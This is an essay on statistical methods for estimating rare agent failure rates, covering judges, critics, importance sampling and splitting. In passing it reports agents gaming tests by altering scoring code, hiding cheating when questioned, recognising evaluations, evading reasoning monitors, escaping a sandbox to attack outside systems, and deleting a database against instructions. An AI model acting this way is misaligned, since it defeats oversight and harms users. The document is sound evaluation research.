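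A good ranking can also produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the scores of failed and safe runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that catches 90% of the failures also flags about 18% of the safe runs. If 1 run in 10,000 fails, there are about 2,000 false alarms for each failure caught. The ranking is still valuable to a developer who reads the flagged runs, because 90% of the failures are in about 18% of the log. But the number of flagged runs is almost useless for estimating the failure rate.

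Karnik and Bansal trained failure critics for offensive text in two ways. The Bellman critic learned using a Bellman equation with a discount, and the outcome critic learned only from the label of the finished text. For Llama2-7b, the Bellman critic flagged 98% of the offensive texts and correctly passed 75% of the harmless ones, while the outcome critic flagged 96% and passed 84%. Across five language models, the Bellman critic gave its first correct warning earlier. For gpt-oss-20b, for example, it did so after about 12 tokens, compared with 29 for the outcome critic.

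Some of the extra false alarms may not be bootstrapping errors. The Bellman critic learned to predict whether the text would be offensive at any point, while the test counted only whether the finished text was offensive. Flagging a passage that looked offensive halfway through but harmless once complete would count as a false alarm.

Either way, the number of flagged texts can't be used as a count of offensive texts. Llama2-7b produced offensive text for 14% of the prompts in one test set, but at the error rates above, the Bellman critic would flag 35% of all texts and the outcome critic 27%.

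### Multiplying the success rates of subtasks

In an early attempt to measure rare outcomes for language-model agents, Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024 to split a task into milestones, start the agent several times from a prepared state at each one, and multiply the success rates. This method doesn't need a learned critic, and short runs from each milestone can replace a huge number of complete ones, as in the earlier example with ten stages. They wanted to know whether agents could complete dangerous tasks, so success was the outcome to worry about.

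Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). Its estimates had less variance than those from counting complete successes, but they were below the true solve rate for many real-world tasks. The researchers attribute this to the method's constraining assumptions. A second method, which used help from a human expert as a proxy for the agent's ability, underestimated the solve rate even more severely on every task.

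The chance of passing two milestones is exactly the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second among runs that passed the first. The bias comes from estimating the second probability with runs started from a prepared state instead. An agent that has passed the first milestone may have found a good approach, which its transcript records. A prepared state that omits this record merges good and bad runs, which is another case of aliasing.

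Suppose an agent finds the right approach in 10% of its runs and then passes every milestone, while in the other runs it passes none. Its true success rate is 10%. If the task has two milestones, the agent also succeeds 10% of the time from a fresh start at either one, so multiplying the two rates, as the milestone method does, gives an estimate of 1%. With four milestones the estimate would be 0.01%, a thousandth of the true rate. The method also misses solutions that skip a milestone or reach the milestones in a different order.

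The product can also be too high, because a prepared state may be tidier than the one the agent would really reach. For example, it may lack the broken configuration files the agent would have left along the way. The later milestones then look easier than they are.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) examines what such a test shows if the agent never passes any milestone. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the least favourable case is a success probability of 8.8% per milestone, so the chance of passing all four in a row is at most $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 17,000. If the developer had instead used all forty attempts on the complete task and seen no success, the upper limit on the chance of completing it would be 8.8%.

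The number of attempts this result covers in deployment depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the result guarantees that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, for instance because a stolen password still works the next day, the same guarantee covers only 10 attempts.

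Both guarantees require that, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone in deployment is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test doesn't check this condition. They also show that limiting the average chance is not enough, using an example like the one above in which a hidden factor determines the outcome of the whole run. The underestimates that Højmark and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that real agents meet the condition. A developer can check part of it by restarting the agent from its own transcripts, but only for milestones that some of its runs have reached.

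## Which of these conditions fail in real deployments?

In real deployments, an automated judge often labels each run as a failure or a safe finish. The judge is usually another language model that reads the transcript, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can far outnumber them. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and nobody can rewind a live service to a saved state. After a model update, earlier logs may no longer reflect how the agent behaves. These problems affect both Monte Carlo estimates and learned critics.

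### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose, as in the second section, that an agent fails once in 10,000 runs and its judge flags 0.1% of harmless runs. If the judge also catches 90% of failures, it flags about 11 in 10,000 runs, so the estimated failure rate is about eleven times the true rate. A critic trained on the same labels learns to make the same overestimate.

The standard correction subtracts the expected false alarms. If the judge flags a fraction $r$ of all runs, and $m$ and $f$ are its miss rate and false-alarm rate as before, the corrected estimate is

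$$\hat u=\frac{r-f}{1-m-f}.$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. In the example it gives $(0.00109-0.001)/0.899$, or 0.0001, which is correct.

For rare failures, however, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The table shows the corrected estimate when the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.10% but the judge's real rate differs slightly.

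| Real false-alarm rate | Estimate if the agent fails in 10% of runs | Estimate if it fails in 0.01% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 9.99% | −0.001% |
| 0.10% | 10.00% | 0.010% |
| 0.11% | 10.01% | 0.021% |

One extra false alarm in 10,000 runs doubles the estimate for the reliable agent, and one fewer makes it negative. Few developers could measure $f$ that precisely. Among 10,000 runs known to be harmless, the judge would flag about ten, give or take three, and an error of three in 10,000 is three times the agent's failure rate. Estimating that failure rate with a relative error of 10% would take about 26 million judged runs, plus another 26 million harmless runs to measure $f$, whereas 1 million runs would be enough with correct labels.

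Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a more general correction on 4,961 chatbot prompts. They used a small set of trusted labels to learn how a cheap judge's scores relate to the truth. The judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 trials without this correction, and about 95% of the time with it. When 5% of the answers had trusted labels, uncertainty about the correction made up roughly 90% of the remaining variance. The trusted labels came from GPT-5. The experiment estimated average answer quality, so it doesn't test the correction on rare failures.

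For rare failures, having people read every flagged run is still the better remedy, since it needs no subtraction. For example, when NIST, the US standards agency, searched old agent transcripts for cheating, its reviewers validated each reported case of successful cheating, though it warned that its tool could have missed others. After such a review the estimate averages $u(1-m)$, so the developer can divide by $1-m$ to correct for the missed failures. An error in $m$ then has a limited effect. If the judge misses 20% of failures and the developer assumes 10%, the result is only 11% too low.

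Measuring $m$ is still difficult. In the example, about one unflagged run in 100,000 is a failure, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. Developers therefore test judges on runs they already know failed.

### How accurate judges are on agent transcripts

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 73 failed runs, 44 from one set of agent tasks and 29 from a retail customer-service test. The judges detected 72% to 100% of the failures, depending on the judge and the test. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught all 44 failures in the first set but only 24 of the 29 in the second.

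Detection here means naming at least one suspicious step, so a judge that flagged every run would score 100%. Every run in the data had failed, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, which matter most when failures are rare. It did test whether the judges located the failures correctly. In the runs it detected, GPT-5-mini named a step at most one step away from 66% of the human-marked failures in the first set and 79% in the second.

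Long transcripts are harder to judge. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test from Meta with 169 transcripts of research agents that cheated, for example by altering the code that scored them. People audited every transcript and marked the exact cheating commands. The transcripts contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them is the cheat. Model judges had to find it, and their score combined the share of cheating commands they flagged with the share of flagged commands that were cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100, Muse Wonder scored 61, and the other six scored below 53. Some flagged many normal commands, while others missed much of the cheating. A judge can flag the wrong command and still be right that the run contains cheating, so these scores don't translate directly into $m$ and $f$.

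In HackBench, 128 transcripts are ordinary ones with cheats inserted and the later outputs edited to match. Only 41 contain cheating that an agent did on its own. If inserted cheats are easier to spot than natural ones, a judge tested on HackBench will appear to miss fewer failures than it really does.

Another way to avoid relying on a judge is to build the detector into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can recognise when an agent takes one. The labels for these shortcuts are then reliable, but an agent that cheats in some other way may escape detection.

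Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable way to detect failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search its cybersecurity tests for agents that broke the rules, and then questioned those agents. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the agents did not consistently admit what they had done, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI estimated how often the language model missed known cases of cheating, and treats its published rates as lower bounds.

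Even the answer key can be wrong. τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, originally had 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of them because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. The agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining tasks. A critic trained to predict failure on the original 50 would have learned to predict agent failures in some cases where the test itself was wrong.

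### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may notice that a task is artificial. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them, as MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. The card also reports that the model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which would raise a judge's miss rate.

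This recognition can bias a count in either direction. If an agent recognises a share $w$ of its test runs and fails in those with probability $v$, while it fails with probability $u$ in all other runs, the count averages

$$wv+(1-w)u.$$

When an agent recognises that it is being tested, the estimated failure rate can be too low or too high, and more runs would not correct the error. An agent that recognises 90% of its tests and never fails in those appears ten times safer than it is. But an agent might also take more shortcuts in a test because it sees the task as a puzzle. If it normally fails once in 10,000 runs, recognises a tenth of its tests and cheats in 1% of those, its measured failure rate averages about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate.

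Experiments by AISI show how hard it is to tell how recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that, in the summer of 2026, AISI found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions online. These actions included trying to trick a person into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. In October, AISI replayed a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, which is some evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt.

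Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were in a test. Their lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

Discarding every run in which an agent mentions a test would not remove the bias. An agent can recognise a test without saying so, and discarding runs would change the mix of tasks. A critic learns from the same runs, so it has no independent way to detect the bias. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, the critic will have seen few examples of how the agent behaves when it doesn't recognise one.

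Test settings can also differ from those used in deployment. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero where possible. They caution that this may overestimate reliability if developers use a higher temperature to get better answers.

### Prices and durations

Judging runs can be cheap. Phan and colleagues paid between $0.11 and $2.46 to judge all 73 of their transcripts, depending on the method, or roughly $1,500 to $34,000 per million transcripts. The most expensive method, AgentRx, calls a language model several times per transcript and took an average of 3.7 minutes on each.

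These transcripts averaged about 64,000 characters, while HackBench's typically exceed a million. The cheaper method of Phan and colleagues saves money by condensing each transcript to 50,000 characters. Condensing a million-character transcript that far would leave out 95% of the text, possibly including the one command that matters.

Human review also takes time. The judge in the first example would flag about 1,090 of every million runs. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each, confirming the roughly 90 failures among them would take 545 hours.

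Running the agent is usually the larger expense. Even at a dollar each, a million runs would cost a million dollars, and a developer would have to spend it again for each new version of the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 finished nearly all its preliminary CHI-Bench runs within about 15 minutes. If each run took that long, a million runs would also need more than 28 years of machine time.

The cost of a run is also hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that the computation an agent used varied a lot between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files. A spending limit on each run cuts off the most expensive runs, which can bias the count in the same way as a time limit.

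### Which environments can be restarted

To restart a run halfway through, a developer has to save everything that can affect the rest of it. This is feasible when the agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. HackBench's agents worked in simple containers and could use only text commands. In τ-bench, the customers and the airline's database are simulated, so a developer can save those too.

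A live deployment involves things that nobody can copy. The developer can restore a database from a backup but can't unsend an email, make a customer forget a conversation, or return another company's server to its earlier state. Failures can also be irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and another in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Repeating such runs on live systems to measure how often they fail would be reckless.

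Developers therefore replace the live parts with simulations, and the estimate depends on how realistic the simulations are. For example, suppose 1% of customers threaten to complain when an agent refuses a refund, and the agent gives in to half of them against company policy. The failure probability after a refusal is then 0.5%. If the simulated customers never make threats, the estimate is zero, however many times the developer restarts the run.

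Isolation can fail as well. A configuration error made one AISI task impossible to solve, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure. Restoring the container would not have undone what the agent did on that service.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the offline environment of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Once runs share information, they are no longer independent, and a trick that one agent discovers can change the outcomes of hundreds of other runs. The usual error bars would then be far too narrow. The average would also measure the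 failure rate of cooperating agents, which may be higher than that of agents working alone.

### Logs from an older model

New versions of a model can behave very differently from the ones they replace. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, publishes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A developer who pooled equal numbers of runs from both versions would estimate the cheating rate at 9.1%, more than twice the newer model's rate, and adding more runs from the older version would make the estimate worse.

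The environment can also change while the model stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues point out that databases move, tools change their formats, and software libraries get updated. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch gradual deterioration that nobody has noticed.

Judges need repeated checks too, because a new model may write in a style that misleads them. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a small set of trusted labels for each new model or period and testing whether the correction still gives the right average. In their experiment, the correction gave the right average for three variants of the original chatbot, but for a deliberately unhelpful variant, true quality was on average 0.31 below the prediction. If failures are rare, a small set of labels would contain hardly any, so it could reveal only a large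 change in the judge's errors.

A critic may let a developer reuse part of an old log if an update changed only some of the agent's behaviour. In the two-state example with $p=0.01$ and $b=0.99$, suppose an update raises the chance of failure on each move from the permission state from 1% to 2%. The overall failure rate then doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Detecting this by counting failures takes about 235,000 complete runs of each version (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level). Detecting it at the permission state takes only about 2,300 single moves from each version. But the developer has to know which state to test, and an update could create a new way to fail that never passes through this state.

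### What current tests measure

Under ordinary conditions, Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times on each of the 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks, or 130 airline runs and 825 GAIA runs per model. Their error bars extend one standard error each way, which would cover the true value only about 68% of the time. A language model judged whether agents had broken rules such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

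Even if an agent broke no rules in its 130 airline runs, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 2.3% by the rule of three, assuming the runs were independent. If the agent always behaved the same way on repeated runs of a task, the 130 runs would count as only 26 observations, one per task, and the limit would be 11%. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

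The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can still have a high average score. This is sensible, but their sample is too small to measure how often rare catastrophes happen.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, about 140 independent runs would give one of similar width. The interval is narrow enough to separate Opus 5.5 from the worst models, but its upper end is more than six times its lower end.

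AISI's cybersecurity tests found higher rates than the best of Gray Swan's. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%.

Failures this common are much easier to count than those in most of the earlier examples. Gray Swan's lowest rate is 80 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and AISI's lowest is 780 times as high. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, 475 runs would produce no failures 95% of the time.

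These cheating rates apply to tasks that give the agent a chance to cheat, and many tasks in real use may not. If one deployed task in 1,000 offers a comparable shortcut and the agent takes it 0.8% of the time, such cheating occurs in 8 runs per million. A developer can use deployment logs to estimate how often these opportunities arise, without waiting for a failure. Multiplying that frequency by the cheating rate gives a plausible overall rate for the kinds of cheating the test covers, but leaves out any that the test's designers didn't think of.

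## How can a critic cut the cost of rollouts without passing on its bias?

A critic can be quite wrong and still save most of the compute needed to estimate a failure rate. The developer can use its predictions to choose which runs to make, or as a first guess to correct with complete runs. Either way, the final estimate uses runs that reached a failure or a safe finish, so a bad critic makes it noisier but doesn't bias it.

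### Making failures more common

Importance sampling alters the agent or its surroundings so that failures happen more often, and then corrects for the change. Let $Q(s,s')$ be the altered probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. A safe run still counts as 0, but a failed run counts as its weight, the ratio of its original probability to its altered one:

$$W=\prod_t\frac{P(s_t,s_{t+1})}{Q(s_t,s_{t+1})}.$$

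If the alteration makes a failing run 100 times as likely, that run counts as a hundredth of a failure. This weighting cancels the change in probability, so the average over altered runs is an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability for any $Q$ that can produce every failing run.

The best choice of $Q$ comes from the true failure probabilities:

$$Q^*(s,s')=\frac{P(s,s')\,u(s')}{u(s)}.$$

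These probabilities sum to 1 because of the Bellman equation. A safe finish has $u=0$, so the altered agent never finishes safely. Each step multiplies the weight by $u(s)/u(s')$. Over a whole run, these factors cancel except for the first numerator, $u(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and the last denominator, which is 1 because the run ends in failure. Every run therefore has weight $u(s_0)$, which is the failure probability being estimated, so the variance is zero.

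In the two-state example with $p=0.01$ and $b=0.99$, the ideal agent always takes the permission. It then fails 99% of the time and gives the permission back the other 1%. Each run has a weight of 0.000101, the true failure probability from A, however many times the agent loops.

In practice $u$ is unknown, so a critic has to approximate it. Suppose the critic's value for A is ten times too high and its other values are correct. The altered agent now returns from B to A about 9% of the time instead of 1%, and the weights vary a little. Eight runs still give a relative error of about 10%, while counting failures needs about 990,000 runs to reach the same error.

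Underestimates are much more dangerous. Suppose an agent leaks a file by email in 0.05% of runs and by a public link in another 0.05%, but the critic assigns almost no risk to the link. The altered agent then leaks by email nearly every time and uses the link once in a million runs. An email leak has a weight of 0.0005, and a link leak has a weight of 500.

With 1,000 altered runs, there is a 99.9% chance of seeing no link leak. The estimate is then 0.0005, half the true rate, and the usual error bar has zero width because all the weights are equal. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the estimate is at least 0.5, about 500 times the true rate. These overestimates make the estimate correct on average, but its variance is 250 times that of plain counting. If the critic gives the link exactly zero risk, the overestimates never occur and the estimate is always half the true rate.

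A developer can limit the variance by drawing a random tenth of the runs from the unaltered agent and computing every weight from the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, so for rare failures the variance is at most about ten times that of counting. In the leak example, the variance falls from 250 times that of counting to about five times.

### Early tests on simulated agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested this idea on a simulated racing car and humanoid. They could choose only the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose, and had to leave what happened afterwards to chance.

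The ideal sampling rule is then to choose starting condition $x$ with probability $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs and $f(x)$ is the probability that it leads to failure. This rule minimizes the variance, which depends on the sum of $p(x)^2f(x)/q(x)$. If two tracks are equally likely to occur but one is 100 times as dangerous, it should be sampled only ten times as often. If all tracks were equally dangerous, changing their sampling probabilities would save no rollouts.

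The humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to train a critic on its own falls. Uesato and colleagues trained the critic on failures from earlier stages of the agent's training, when it fell more often. This works if the weaker agents fail in situations similar to those where the final agent fails. The overall level of the critic's predictions doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by the same factor leaves the sampling rule unchanged.

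They measured how many runs it took to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time:

| Agent | Counting | Guided by the critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

Finding a single failure was even easier, taking a median of 198 times fewer runs for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Unlike an estimate, which has to cover every dangerous situation, a search can focus on the most dangerous one. The reference rates came from 5 million runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid, so a large group of failures that the critic missed would probably have shown up as an error.

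In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) altered the environment at every step. A TD critic learned the failure probabilities, and the simulator used them to move towards $Q^*$. Each event kept a minimum probability so that the ratios stayed bounded. In a small grid world where the agent failed about once in 250 runs, this method converged in 552 runs, while counting failures took 19,306. The number of steps fell by a smaller factor, about nine, because the altered runs were longer.

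Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they report the critic's own value as the estimate. They prove that this estimate converges to the true value when the critic is a table, but the proof doesn't extend to the function approximators they use for larger problems. A developer can avoid relying on the critic by freezing the altered simulator and averaging the weights of new complete runs.

### Importance sampling for language models

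With a language model, the developer can sample from an altered copy that produces the failure more often, then weight each sample by the product, over all generated tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the copy's. If the model is an agent, the probabilities of responses from its tools and the rest of its environment cancel, because the alteration doesn't affect them. The developer needs the token probabilities of both models, which usually requires access to their parameters.

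*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five chat models give a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when 10,000 random answers were sampled for each request. Most of the risk was therefore in rare answers that a single test would miss.

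Their estimates matched those from counting but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities, because each count came from 10,000 answers and the researchers left out requests with a count of zero. Even a count of ten is compatible with any rate from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

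Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. This sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to how the model responds when other users word the same question differently.

Yang and colleagues tested their method, Iterative Unalignment, on even rarer events. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), and more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion. In most tests the event was a chosen token appearing in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, which is harmless but easy to verify.

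For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as counting, even including the training of the altered model. At 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts, while counting needed about 92 million.

The gains were smaller for events that required three chosen tokens. After including the computation used for training, the best gain was 35 times if the tokens had to appear in order and 11 times if they could appear in any order. For one fairly common event, with a probability of about 1 in 390, the method took 59 times as much computation as counting.

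The variance formula of Yang and colleagues shows where the difficulty lies. Let $r$ be the share of altered runs that fail, and $c$ the standard deviation of the failed runs' weights divided by their average. With $N$ runs,

$$(\text{relative error})^2=\frac1N\left(\frac{1+c^2}{r}-1\right).$$

If half the altered runs fail and $c=1$, then 1,000 runs give a relative error of about 5%. Raising $r$ is not enough, because an altered model that repeats one kind of failure can have a very large $c$. We can't reliably detect this from a sample, since the failures missing from it have the largest weights and are the least likely to be sampled.

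It is therefore safer to make too many kinds of run more common than too few. If the failure is an unauthorised deletion, favouring every run with a delete command wastes samples on harmless deletions, but favouring only one way of deleting files gives very large weights to runs that delete them in other ways.

Yang and colleagues obtained their reference probabilities with a method that agent developers could sometimes use directly. For each output, they added up the model's probability of writing the chosen token next at every position where the token had not yet appeared. Every output therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it.

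If a failure consists of issuing one specific command, and the developer can compute that command's probability at each step, the developer can add up these probabilities instead of counting failures. In the two-state example, each visit to B would add 0.01 to the total, whether or not the run failed there. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 10,000 runs instead of 990,000. The method is unbiased and doesn't need a critic or an altered agent, but it doesn't work if the failure can take too many forms to list.

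### Splitting runs that get close

Splitting restarts the agent from saved states closer and closer to failure, without changing its behaviour, as in the ten-stage example in the fourth section. Here the developer defines the stages by thresholds on the critic's prediction. The estimate is again the product of the observed pass rates.

Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the thresholds divide the way to it into four stages, each with a pass rate of 0.1. With 1,000 partial runs per stage, the squared relative error of each pass rate is $0.9/(0.1\times1000)=0.009$. If the stages are independent, the relative error of the product is

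$$\sqrt{1.009^4-1}\approx19\%.$$

With 4,000 complete runs, counting has a relative error of about 158%. It would need some 270,000 complete runs to match splitting.

The thresholds don't have to be exact. With the same 4,000 partial runs, two equal stages would give an error of 32%, and eight would give 19%. If a poor critic produced three stages with pass rates of 0.5 and a last stage with a pass rate of 0.0008, the error would be 112%. Most of the saving would be gone, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

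To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer fixes the thresholds and the number of restarts before collecting the data, picks at random among the saved states, and restores everything that can affect the rest of the run. A run that fails without crossing the remaining thresholds counts as having crossed them all. The restarts from one stage share the total weight of the runs that reached it, and random selection doesn't change the average risk of failure from that point on. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the agent loops or the critic's summary leaves something out.

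Differences between states that the critic overlooks can still make the estimate noisy. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 first-stage runs cross the threshold, each has a 1% chance that the agent has misread its instructions, and these misreadings cause nearly all the failures. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 saved states contains a misreading, in which case even millions of restarts from them would give an estimate near zero. The error formula above assumes that all saved states at a stage carry about the same risk. A developer can test this assumption by repeating the whole procedure from new first-stage runs and comparing the results.

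Splitting needs no token probabilities, so it also works with a model the developer can reach only through a company's interface. But it needs restarts, which most live services don't allow.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal activations of small transformers instead of to whole runs. The method is unbiased in its ideal form, but their version samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so any difference between the fitted distribution and the real one biases the estimate.

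Sequential Monte Carlo, which is closely related to splitting, moves many runs forward together. After a step, it copies or drops runs according to how much the critic's prediction has changed. If the prediction doubles, a run becomes two copies on average, each with half the weight. If the prediction halves, the run is kept half the time, with double the weight. The expected total weight stays the same, so the final weighted count of failures is unbiased as long as the critic never predicts zero for a state that can still lead to failure.

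In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used this technique with language-model agents that shop online, run simulated science experiments and craft items in a game. The agents were black boxes, and a separate network predicted future rewards from their partial runs. The method beat prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method that requires access to the model's weights.

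The work aimed to find successful runs, so it did not need an accurate failure rate. It does show that copying and pruning are practical for language-model agents over many steps. The driving and humanoid tests measured failure rates over many steps, but their agents were not language models. Angell et al. and Yang et al. tested only single outputs.

### Correcting the critic's average prediction

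A critic can also supply a first estimate that complete runs correct. Suppose a developer has a large collection of $N$ tasks and can afford to run the agent on only $n$ tasks drawn from the same mix. The critic predicts a failure probability $v(s)$ for every task from its starting state. If $y_j$ is 1 when run $j$ fails and 0 otherwise, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat u=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}v(s_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j-v(s_j)\bigr).$$

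The first term is the critic's average prediction over many cases that take little compute, and the second is its average error on complete runs. If the critic is 0.01 too high on average, the second term subtracts 0.01, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the critic is. Statisticians call $v$ a control variate.

The critic must not be trained on the runs used to correct it. If it had memorised their outcomes, it would have no errors on them, and its predictions for other runs would go uncorrected. The developer can train one critic on each half of the runs, correct each critic with the half it was not trained on, and average the two estimates.

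For rare failures the saving is often tiny. With a perfect critic and a very large $N$, the variance is

$$\frac{u-E[v^2]}{n},$$

where $E[v^2]$ is the average squared prediction. Counting has a variance of about $u/n$, so the critic removes a share $E[v^2]/u$ of it. That share equals the average predicted risk of the runs that go on to fail. If those runs typically start with a predicted risk of 1%, even a perfect critic saves only 1% of the runs. If their average predicted risk is 90%, it saves 90%.

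When the complete runs contain no failures, the second term is minus the average prediction on those runs. The two terms then nearly cancel, so the estimate is close to zero, and possibly negative, even if the agent would fail in runs that the developer has not seen.

The critic is more useful if it reads the beginning of each run and helps decide which runs to finish. Suppose that after the first tenth of each run, it picks out 1% of the runs, and these contain 99% of the later failures. The developer finishes all of these and a random tenth of the rest, counting each failure in that random tenth as ten. The total cost falls by about 80%, while the variance of the estimated failure rate rises by only 9%.

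If the critic's 1% contained only half of the failures, the variance would be 5.5 times that of counting. Since each run would cost a fifth as much, the estimate would be slightly less precise than counting on the same budget, but still unbiased. Physicists who simulate particles call this method of random stopping "Russian roulette". It doesn't need saved states or token probabilities, but the developer must be able to abandon runs safely.

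The two ideas can work together. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the developer finishes run $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 for a finished run and 0 for an abandoned one. The estimate is then

$$\hat u=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[v(s_i)+\frac{c_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(y_i-v(s_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $s_i$ is now the state in which the developer makes the decision. This estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is correct on average if either the probabilities $\pi_i$ or the critic's predictions are right. When the developer decides at random, the $\pi_i$ are known. When crashes interrupt the runs, the developer has to estimate them, and a good critic then offers some protection against mistakes.

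### Reusing an old log

Developers can also use importance weights to estimate a new agent's failure rate from an older version's logs, without running the new agent. This is called off-policy estimation. Each logged run gets a weight equal to the product, over its actions, of the new agent's probability of taking that action divided by the old agent's. In long runs, these weights vary too widely to give a reliable estimate.

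Suppose the old agent chose equally often between two commands at every step, and the new one chooses the first 66% of the time. The ratio at each step is either 1.32 or 0.68. Its average is 1 and its average square is about 1.10. Over $T$ steps, the average squared weight is about $1.10^T$, so a log of $n$ runs is about as informative as $n/1.10^T$ runs of the new agent.

| Steps per run | Average squared weight | Value of 10,000 logged runs |
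|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 1,400 runs |
| 50 | 130 | 76 runs |
| 100 | 17,000 | less than one run |

This happens even if neither command is related to failure. After 100 steps a typical weight is about 0.005, and a few enormous weights bring the average up to 1. A log with ten failures will probably include none of those enormous weights, so the estimate will usually be far too low.

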